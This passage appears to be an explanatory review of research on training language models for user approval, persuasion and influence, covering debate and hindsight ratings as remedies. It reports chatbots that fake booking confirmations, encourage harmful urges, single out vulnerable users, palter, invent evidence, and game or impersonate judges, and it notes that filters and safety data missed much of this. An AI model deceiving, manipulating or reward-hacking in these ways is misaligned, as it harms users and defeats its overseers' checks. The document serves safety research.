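In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on user approval. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

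They built four settings, and at first all the simulated users were willing to reward bad behaviour:

- In the booking setting, a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket. The booking tool always fails, but the user cannot see the error and dislikes hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.
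- In the therapy setting, users describe a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them and sometimes explained how to do it.
- In the advice setting, users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling. Those who try it have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
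- In the political setting, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. The false booking confirmations resemble deceptive inflation, except that the chatbot writes the misleading evidence itself.

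Because not all real users would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. The chatbot could read short notes on each user. The notes implied that users who would reward harmful advice were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice and everyone else appropriate advice.

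In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to target them even when the notes didn't mention gullibility and differed only in a favourite colour. In another follow-up, all users began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out who was vulnerable from the conversation. It targeted them less accurately, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with others.

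A house broker who can't tell naive buyers from strategic ones must give both the same reports, so misleading the naive buyers risks losing the strategic buyers' trust. A chatbot that can tell the two apart can mislead the few users who reward it for doing so and still get good ratings from everyone else.

### How the filters and safety data fared

Williams and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. They tried basing the vetoes on a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and also tried using vetoed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

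In the booking setting, filtering could stop the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking. The judge often missed the steering, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

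The researchers also mixed in standard safety data, which teaches a model to prefer harmless answers. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. But those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, including in the version with 2% vulnerable users. A test is unlikely to detect behaviour that only vulnerable users see if it never presents such a user.

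Asking the model to explain itself didn't help much either. Williams and colleagues gave a trained therapy chatbot a private scratchpad to use before answering. In it, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes wrote that it would avoid mentioning the dangers. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence that it intended to manipulate.

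### Competing for sales, votes and engagement

The simulated users in those experiments rewarded specific kinds of bad behaviour. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a milder reward, based on which message an audience preferred. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for Amazon electronics, campaign statements for real election candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to stay truthful.

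For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of them chose. The other, which El and Zou call text feedback, also taught it to predict each person's comments. GPT-4o then compared the new messages with the original descriptions, biographies and articles, and flagged problems.

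El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, 4.9% more votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

A 6.3% increase in sales means that the trained model's pitch beat the original model's in 56.3% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The increases in bad behaviour are relative, and the starting rates were often low. The sales and election pairs combine results from different training runs, but the table keeps each run's results together.

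| Task | Model and method | Comparisons won | Share of messages flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, imitation | 56.3% | Misrepresentation: 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, imitation | 50.1% | Misrepresentation: 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Votes | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.08% → 6.41%; populism: 23.02% → 24.97% |
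| Votes | Qwen, imitation | 52.4% | Disinformation: 5.70% → 6.97%; populism: 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Engagement | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.66% → 4.79%; harmful encouragement: 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Engagement | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.78% → 5.53%; harmful encouragement: 0.98% → 1.37% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The social media result for Qwen is much stronger, since its rate of disinformation nearly tripled and repeated checks gave similar results. But Llama's disinformation fell on the same task while its posts became more popular.

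El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second audience, whose members they described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18.0%, compared with 29.1% for the first audience, and populism rose by 19.3%, compared with 9.8%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and harmful encouragement fell by 5.7%. The increases in misrepresentation and populism therefore look more robust than the other effects. Populism is a different kind of problem from misrepresentation, though, because a populist slogan need not give the listener a false belief.

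The effects are smaller than in the booking and therapy settings, probably because misleading the audience did less to increase the reward. The audience chose between two messages from the same model, and an accurate pitch could win. Some winning pitches happened to include invented details that the audience couldn't check, such as a material for a phone case or watch case that the product description doesn't mention.

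### Comparing claims with the model's own beliefs

A false claim can be an honest mistake. Researchers therefore need to know what a model represents as true to tell whether rewarding it for approval makes it less accurate or less honest.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants. Each customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. Only the assistant could see the full list of features. A larger language model played the customers, who rated the conversation before finding out whether the product met their needs. A customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product with the feature, it was the lowest price of any such product on offer divided by the price paid. By the end of training, most conversations with one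 of the assistants earned five stars out of five, but its customers' average utility was −0.71.

The same group then studied these assistants' claims in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't settle the question. The table gives the share of cases in which an assistant based on Llama-3-8B told the customer that the product had the feature.

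| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To measure beliefs, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth:

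index = 1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|

The index is near 0 for an honest speaker and also for a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of their beliefs. The correlation between claims and beliefs is positive for the honest speaker and negative for the liar. An index near 1 means that the speaker's claims have little to do with their beliefs. In the house sale, a truthful broker has an index of 0, and a broker who calls two thirds of defective houses "sound" has an index of about 0.59. The index approaches 1 as the broker gets closer to calling every house "sound".

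Training on approval raised the assistants' index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly still knew the truth but had become less committed to reporting it. That conclusion holds only if the multiple-choice answers measure the models' beliefs well. If they do, teaching the models more about the products would not have fixed the problem.

Outright falsehoods increased, and paltering also became more common in the shopping conversations. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, so a check that looks only for false sentences would miss it. It also became more harmful. Before training, a conversation with paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility, after controlling for three other kinds of misleading language. After training, the loss was 0.89.

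The evidence on paltering is weaker than the evidence on false claims, because a language model did the labelling and people find these categories hard to apply. Human judges agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, although the model's labels matched the majority's in 70% to 90% of cases. On a set of 2,400 varied scenarios, each kind of misleading language became only about 8 to 10 percentage points more common, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shopping conversations.

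### What simulated users can and cannot show

All these models learned from simulated people. Researchers could therefore control what was true, hide an error from the user, or set the share of vulnerable users at exactly 2%. This would be hard to do with people who have real addictions. The experiments show that an ordinary training method and a reward for approval are enough to make a safety-trained model deceive if users reward deception.

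Experiments with simulated users can't show how often real users respond as the simulated ones do, and therefore how often the problem would arise in practice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their booking tool fails unrealistically often, and that risky choices don't usually turn out well in real life. They argue that this matters less because 2% of users are enough for the problem to arise, and some real users probably do respond like the simulated ones. El and Zou point out that real people may have other sources of information and may punish a model for making things up, which would weaken the effect they found. Any method that relies on simulated listeners to report beliefs also depends on how realistic they are.

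Some results carry over to people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the model trained with text feedback. Participants said they would be more likely to buy from the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same share as with the simulated audience. This shows that training on simulated customers' responses can make a model more persuasive to real customers, but not that the descriptions misled anyone or that training on real customers' choices would have produced the same habits.

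Evidence from commercial chatbots is thinner. Companies train on audience responses, as Meta did with clicks on advertisements. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One of the companies, Chai Research, had described training its chatbots for engagement, and screenshots from a case on its app show behaviour similar to that in the experiments. The link between feedback training and this behaviour is a conjecture, since a chatbot might behave this way for other reasons, such as what it learned from its original training text.

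### Ratings after the consequences are known

The main proposed remedy is to ask for the rating later. In the house sale, a buyer who rates the broker after moving in gives the truthful broker an average of 0.4 and the broker who always says "sound" an average of −0.2. The ranking is now correct, because the rating depends on the house instead of on what the buyer expected.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones to collect ratings is hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, another language model simulates what would happen after the customer decides, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. The rater sees this before judging the conversation.

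The simulation has to ignore what the assistant said about the product, so that the assistant can't improve its rating just by raising the customer's hopes. This works even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, although the assistant might still benefit from the errors by recommending products that the simulation overrates. In the experiments, a less accurate simulation worked almost as well. Hindsight ratings raised average utility from −0.71 to +0.18 when a large model simulated the outcomes, and to +0.12 when the simulation used the small model on which the assistant was based.

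Liang and colleagues also tested the assistants on 200 people, who were told to shop for products with particular features. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Both groups rated the conversation before and after learning whether anything they had bought met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
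|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Right after the conversation, people liked the two assistants about equally. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

The method works best when consequences arrive soon and are easy to check. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping the simulation early causes less error the more steps the simulation covers, provided later consequences count for less. A buyer can check a television's resolution in one step, but the effects of career or medical advice may take years to appear and have many causes. Liang and colleagues say such cases will need more adaptive simulations.

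Hindsight also leaves the speaker with an instrumental control incentive over the listener's beliefs, because the outcome still depends on the listener's decisions. The incentive now favours beliefs that lead to good outcomes, whether or not they are true. A health assistant that exaggerates a risk to persuade a patient to take a useful medicine could earn an excellent rating, unless the patient later learns of the exaggeration.

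Users never discover some mistakes. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have lost approval for it. The booking chatbot could similarly hide a failed booking by talking the traveller out of the trip. A traveller with a false confirmation would discover the lie at the airport, but one who decided not to go might never learn that the booking tool had failed.

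## Rewarding a change in the listener's beliefs or behaviour

A rating given after the consequences is more accurate, but it is still a single number for a whole exchange. If a broker sends twenty messages and the buyer then buys, the commission doesn't show which message led to the purchase. An influence reward addresses this by crediting the speaker for each change in what a listener believes or does, soon after the message that caused it.

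Social deduction games show why designers want such a reward. In games like Werewolf and Avalon, some players have secret roles, and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained language models on six of these games with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38, and in Avalon it averaged about 0.25 over all of training. A player can argue well and lose because others vote badly, or accuse the wrong person and still win, so a win is weak evidence that any particular message was good.

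Outcome rewards also give an agent nothing to learn from when every attempt ends the same way. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a persuader by comparing four attempts at each conversation. With outcome rewards alone, all four attempts earned the same reward in 21% of cases. In another run, they added a reward for changes in the listener's belief, which differed between attempts in 83% of the cases where the outcome rewards still tied.

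### What else the speaker might have done

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early influence reward based on the listener's actions. It compares two sets of probabilities for what the listener will do next. The first set, P, takes the speaker's actual choice as given. The second, Q, is an average over everything the speaker might have done instead, weighted by how likely each alternative was. The speaker's reward is the divergence between them:

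D(P‖Q) = sum over the listener's actions a of P(a) × log [P(a) / Q(a)]

The divergence is zero if the speaker's choice made no difference and grows as P moves away from Q. With several listeners, the speaker's reward is the sum of their divergences. Averaged over many situations, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

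The formula contains no term for truth or for the listener's welfare. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that agents earn this reward whether or not their influence benefits its targets. In the house sale, the naive buyer always buys after hearing "sound" and never after hearing "defective". A truthful broker calls 40% of houses "sound", so Q gives a purchase a probability of 0.4. Using base-2 logarithms, the broker earns log(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits, for saying "sound" and log(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits, for saying "defective", which averages 0.97 bits per house.

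| Broker's policy | Average influence reward (bits) | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| Always say the opposite of the truth | 0.97 | −0.6 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | −0.1 |
| Always say "sound" | 0 | −0.2 |

The reward is the same for an honest broker as for one who always lies, and it is highest for a broker whose reports vary regardless of the house's condition. A broker who always says "sound" earns nothing, because the buyer's response never varies.

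Jaques and colleagues nevertheless found that the reward improved cooperation. They tested it in two games where five agents gather apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and in Harvest, they stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. In one experiment, each agent could also send symbols with no fixed meaning. The agents' movements earned only the game's own reward, while their messages could also earn the influence reward. Together, these agents scored 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for agents trained by a standard method without messages. Agents that could send messages but earned no influence reward learned more slowly and scored less for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting rewarded messages only for their influence.

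Jaques and colleagues attribute this result to the listener's freedom to ignore messages. A listener rewarded only for collecting apples has no reason to respond to a symbol unless doing so helps it collect more. Consistent with this, across 100 training conditions, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to collect the most reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was also rare, exceeding its average in less than 10% of time steps, which suggests that listeners responded only when a message was useful.

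However, a listener's freedom to ignore reports gives less protection than this suggests. Suppose the house buyer has learned exactly how the broker behaves and ignores uninformative reports. The influence reward is then highest, at 1 bit, whenever the broker sells exactly half the houses. The broker can do this by calling every sound house and one in six defective ones "sound", which gives the buyer an average gain of 0.3. The broker can also do it by calling five in eight sound houses and five in twelve defective ones "sound", which gives the buyer an average gain of zero. A buyer who can ignore the broker won't lose on average, but the broker gets the same reward whether or not the buyer gains.

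The protection also depends on repeated dealings. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost influence, but that this may not hold in one-off exchanges. For example, a customer who buys only one house has little chance to learn which brokers to ignore.

Later designs modify the speaker's reward. *PIMAEX* (2025) adds a term that multiplies the speaker's influence by the influenced agent's reward, so the speaker shares in the gains and losses it causes. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) pairs the reward for influence with one for being open to influence from others. When both agents sought only influence, an agent with private information had more trouble guiding its partner to the right place.

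### Moving beliefs toward a known answer

A designer who knows the right answer during training can pay only for influence in its direction. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks while an imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players talk and then vote on whom to eject. Between messages, the program reads off the probability that each living crewmate would vote for each player. If B is the sum of the crewmates' probabilities for the true imposter, then a crewmate who has just spoken earns

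speaking reward = B after the message − B before the message

If a message raises one crewmate's probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and another's from 0.4 to 0.5, the speaker earns 0.3. The speaker would earn a negative reward if the same message turned the crewmates against an innocent player. The reward is therefore a simple accuracy reward as well as an influence reward.

A speaker can't learn much from listeners who don't understand the discussion, so Sarkar and colleagues also trained crewmates to predict the imposter after each message. Untrained models won less than 20% of games. Training on wins and completed tasks helped considerably, training them to listen as well improved the win rate dramatically, and adding the speaking reward gave a further but relatively small gain. Crewmates trained with all three won twice as often as those trained only on wins and completed tasks. Even without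 a speaking reward, crewmates shared their suspicions in coherent messages, and better listeners made better use of those messages.

The imposters trained with the same speaking reward but with its sign reversed, so an imposter gained by lowering B. They learned to accuse others in the style of a crewmate, and sometimes succeeded. As the two sides trained against each other over several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

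Crewmates share a goal and earn a reward for moving belief toward the truth, but Sarkar and colleagues report that they still lied, often making up evidence and saying whatever was most convincing to get the real imposter ejected. An invented sighting of the imposter leaving the scene raises B as much as a real one. The reward covers only the listener's answer to one question, so it doesn't penalise the speaker for spreading false beliefs about anything else. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game and suggest training for truthfulness as well.

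When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes found a way to win without informing anyone, by adopting a convention of staying silent and ejecting whoever spoke. The researchers prevented this by freezing one crewmate's behaviour during training, so the others couldn't rely on it to follow a new convention.

### Training reading and influence separately

After finding that wins alone were a poor training signal, Zhang and colleagues divided social skill into social reading and social influence. The reward for social reading, which means working out hidden roles, scores the speaker's own beliefs against the true roles. The reward for social influence, which means getting other players to act as intended, depends on what those players do next.

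The models reliably got better at working out which side other players were on. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went from about 55% to 78% accuracy at identifying teams in Avalon, and from about 0.46 to 0.65 on a measure of how well it identified the werewolves in Werewolf.

Influence improved too, but less evenly. In one task, the model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives. It earned reward by getting the other players to vote for someone innocent. The share of votes that went to its chosen target rose by 28.7% for the best model and by 2.1% for the weakest. In Avalon, the researchers measured influence more directly, by having the other players vote on a proposed team before and after reading the trained model's message. The model earned reward when the second vote went the intended way. All five models improved, by 10.6% to 21.3%.

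Influence can do harm when the speaker is wrong. In Werewolf, a player who persuades others to vote out the wrong person does more damage than one whom nobody follows. Zhang and colleagues prompted untrained models to state their beliefs about hidden roles, to plan their influence on others, or to do both. Playing the good side, Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with neither prompt, 30% when it only stated its beliefs, 12% when it only planned its influence, and 34% when it did both.

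The researchers then trained whole teams on both rewards. They added smaller rewards for events such as voting out an opponent, and penalties for badly formatted answers and for illegally revealing secret information. They recorded wins but did not reward them directly. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained team won 72% to 96% of its games against each of nine models playing the wolves. Some of this success may reflect coordination between copies of one model, because the same trained model controlled every player on its side and, unlike in Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, no teammate was frozen.

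In the game Werewolf, the good side's influence reward counts votes against real werewolves, which ties it to the truth, while the werewolves' reward counts votes against innocent players. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion may increase influence without making the listener's beliefs more truthful. They recommend also checking whether the speaker understands the situation and whether the change in the listener serves a legitimate shared goal.

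### Paying for belief change at every turn

Liu and colleagues' method, PROBE-RPO, applies an influence reward to ordinary persuasion. A small language model tries to persuade a larger, frozen one to accept a proposal, for example to adopt a new hospital protocol. The persuadee has a hidden personality and a reason to resist, such as a strong conviction or a dislike of pressure. After each reply, the program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the persuadee three yes-or-no questions:

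- whether the persuader has shown real understanding of its worries
- whether the persuader is persuasive
- whether it feels more open to the proposal than before

The score for each question is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The average of the three scores, B, runs from −1 to +1. The persuader's reward for turn t is

(B after turn t − B after turn t−1) / 2

Over a conversation of T turns, all the intermediate values cancel:

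(B₁ − B₀)/2 + (B₂ − B₁)/2 + … + (B_T − B_{T−1})/2 = (B_T − B₀)/2

The rewards form a telescoping sum, so the persuader can't earn more by prolonging the conversation or by repeatedly lowering and raising the persuadee's openness, since each rise only cancels an earlier fall. In one test conversation, a laboratory manager asked a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing. The five turns earned 0.000, 0.010, 0.716, 0.242 and 0.032, for a total of 1, the maximum for any conversation. Most of the reward went to the third turn, in which the manager proposed a concrete 30-day plan, and the fourth, which left the terms to the scientist. A reward based only on the final acceptance couldn't have distinguished those turns from the others.

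Bonuses based on differences like these often leave the best policy unchanged, but this is guaranteed only if the last term in the sum is the same however the conversation ends. Here the last term, B_T, depends on what the persuader said. Since B₀ is fixed before the persuader speaks, the bonus amounts to a reward for the final belief. If the designer replaced B_T with a constant, every conversation would earn the same total bonus. The bonus could then help identify useful turns during training without favouring any final belief.

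A house broker shows how the best policy can change. Suppose the broker earns the buyer's actual gain plus λ times the change in the buyer's belief that the house is sound. For a defective house and a naive buyer, the two possible reports earn

"sound": −1 + λ × (0.857 − 0.4)

"defective": 0 + λ × (0.069 − 0.4)

Without the bonus, honesty is best. Lying becomes better once λ × 0.788 exceeds 1, which happens when λ is above about 1.27.

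Liu and colleagues limit this problem by adding a judge's score for the persuader's strategy to the outcome reward, which ranges from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection. They compared versions of the reward on 120 new scenarios.

| Reward used in training | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 5.0% | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| Outcome only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
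| Outcome and strategy score | 35.8% | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| Belief change only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| All three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 9.2% |

Belief change is therefore useful to reward alongside the outcome, but works poorly in its place. Its weight also matters. The combined reward in the table uses a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 1, the best version of the persuader moved the persuadee's measured belief just as far, but won full acceptance in only 30.0% of conversations. Asking about the persuadee's concerns raised the belief score most, while spelling out who would do what and when did most to secure acceptance. The researchers did only one training run at each weight, so the best weight is uncertain.

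This persuader faces none of the pressures toward truth found in the games. The three questions don't cover whether the proposal is good or the persuader's claims are true. The persuader gets more reward for winning acceptance even when the persuadee would be better off refusing, and the persuadee never learns from being misled. Liu and colleagues suggest also asking whether the persuadee felt pressured, and counting that against the persuader, but they haven't tested this change or tried the persuader on people. Such skills seem to transfer between listeners, since *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that small models trained to persuade one language model also became more persuasive to others. The skills can include fabrication, which *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found rose sharply when training rewarded belief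 change.

### Debate: paying two speakers to pull in opposite directions

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue before a judge, with each rewarded for winning. Each debater's reward is a pure influence reward, because it depends only on which debater the judge picks. But the debate is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

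Giving two agents opposing rewards is not enough to make what they say informative. Suppose one broker earns a point if the buyer buys the house and a rival earns a point if the buyer doesn't. If the buyer can't check anything they say, each broker has the same goal and can make the same claims whether the house is sound or defective. Neither can do better against the other when the house is sound than when it is defective, so sales can't depend on its condition. A strategic buyer would lose on average from such purchases, so never buys.

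Debate should favour truth when true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Falsely claiming that the house is sound becomes risky if the rival can point to a damp patch and the buyer can check it. If the house is sound, the rival has no damp patch to point to. Theorists try to design rules that let a judge with limited ability reliably reach the right answer by checking only small parts of an argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes this research and its progress on the obfuscated argument problem, in which a debater makes a persuasive case whose errors are too hard to find.

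Recent evidence from human judges is encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a statistically significant change. So debate did better than one-sided persuasion, but judges still chose the wrong statement over 40% of the time. Accuracy on related questions that the debate hadn't covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this was not statistically significant.

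Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could have been chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher after hearing a critic than after hearing only the proposer's defence, on a measure that weighs correct and incorrect answers equally.

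Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. This explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairs. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight game by Engels and colleagues. Debate did best, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

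These experiments used models that had not been trained to win the debates, so they don't show how training on the reward changes a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that directly at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model called Alice solved mathematics problems, and a weaker, frozen model judged whether her answers were right. In the debate version, a critic called Bob responded to Alice before the judge voted. Alice's reward was r, the share of the judge's eight votes that favoured her, and Bob's was 1 − r. The same model played both roles, and neither reward was calculated using the correct answers.

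Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and she began inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, she did this almost every time. With Bob, these tricks didn't develop, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, her accuracy with Bob stayed near its peak. This matters because a designer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

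Bob's instructions in the main experiment were to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, sometimes objecting to small ambiguities in the question instead. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it left less room to explain subtle errors. With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's work, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the judge more accurate, even though she also used capital letters and accusations to win.

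Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. Their success is limited to mathematics, where a judge can check individual steps. On questions of value or taste, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

They also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant defending Alice's solution or attacking it. The critic learned to accurately classify solutions as right or wrong when trained only to do that, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

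## Rewarding the accuracy of the listener's beliefs

An accuracy reward depends on how close the listener's belief ends up to the truth, whatever the listener then does. The Among Us crewmates had a simple accuracy reward for speaking, because they earned it by raising suspicion of the real imposter.

### The informative speaker

The best-known version comes from the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models of how people choose and interpret words. Scontras and colleagues describe its speaker, who knows the true state of the world and tends to choose messages with a high value of

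utility = log(probability the listener gives to the true state) − cost of the message

The penalty for sending a message is usually based on effort, such as the message's length. The logarithm of the listener's probability for the truth is 0 when the listener is certain of the truth, and falls without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Suppose a speaker and a listener see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker means the blue circle, and the reward is the log of the probability the listener gives it. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the two blue objects equal probability, so the reward is log 0.5, or −0.69. "Circle" fits only the blue circle, so it earns 0. Both words are true, but the more informative one earns more. "Green" would rule out the blue circle and earn minus infinity, so this speaker never says anything false to a listener who takes words literally.

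In the house sale, a truthful broker leaves the naive buyer with a probability of 0.857 on the truth when the house is sound and 0.931 when it is defective. Ignoring the cost of speaking, the average reward is

0.4 × log 0.857 + 0.6 × log 0.931 ≈ −0.10

A broker who always says "sound" earns

0.4 × log 0.857 + 0.6 × log 0.143 ≈ −1.23

| Broker's policy | Average accuracy reward | Buyer's average gain |
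|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | −0.10 | 0.4 |
| Say nothing | −0.67 | 0 |
| Always say "defective" | −1.11 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | −1.17 | −0.1 |
| Always say "sound" | −1.23 | −0.2 |
| Always say the opposite of the truth | −2.24 | −0.6 |

The honest broker now scores highest and the broker who always lies scores lowest, whereas the influence reward based on the buyer's actions gave them the same score. Staying silent scores higher than always saying "sound", because a confident mistake is penalized more than doubt. The reward also gives a strategic buyer a reason to believe the broker without a published rule, because a false report now lowers the broker's score.

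The broker still has an instrumental control incentive over the buyer's belief, since the belief determines the reward. The incentive is now to make the belief accurate, but it doesn't restrict how the broker does so.

Scontras and colleagues derive the formula from the more general aim of matching the listener's probabilities to the speaker's. A mistaken speaker serves that aim by passing the mistake on. Training that scores the listener's beliefs against the facts is stricter, because the speaker has to be right as well as honest.

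### Cooperative speakers who exaggerate

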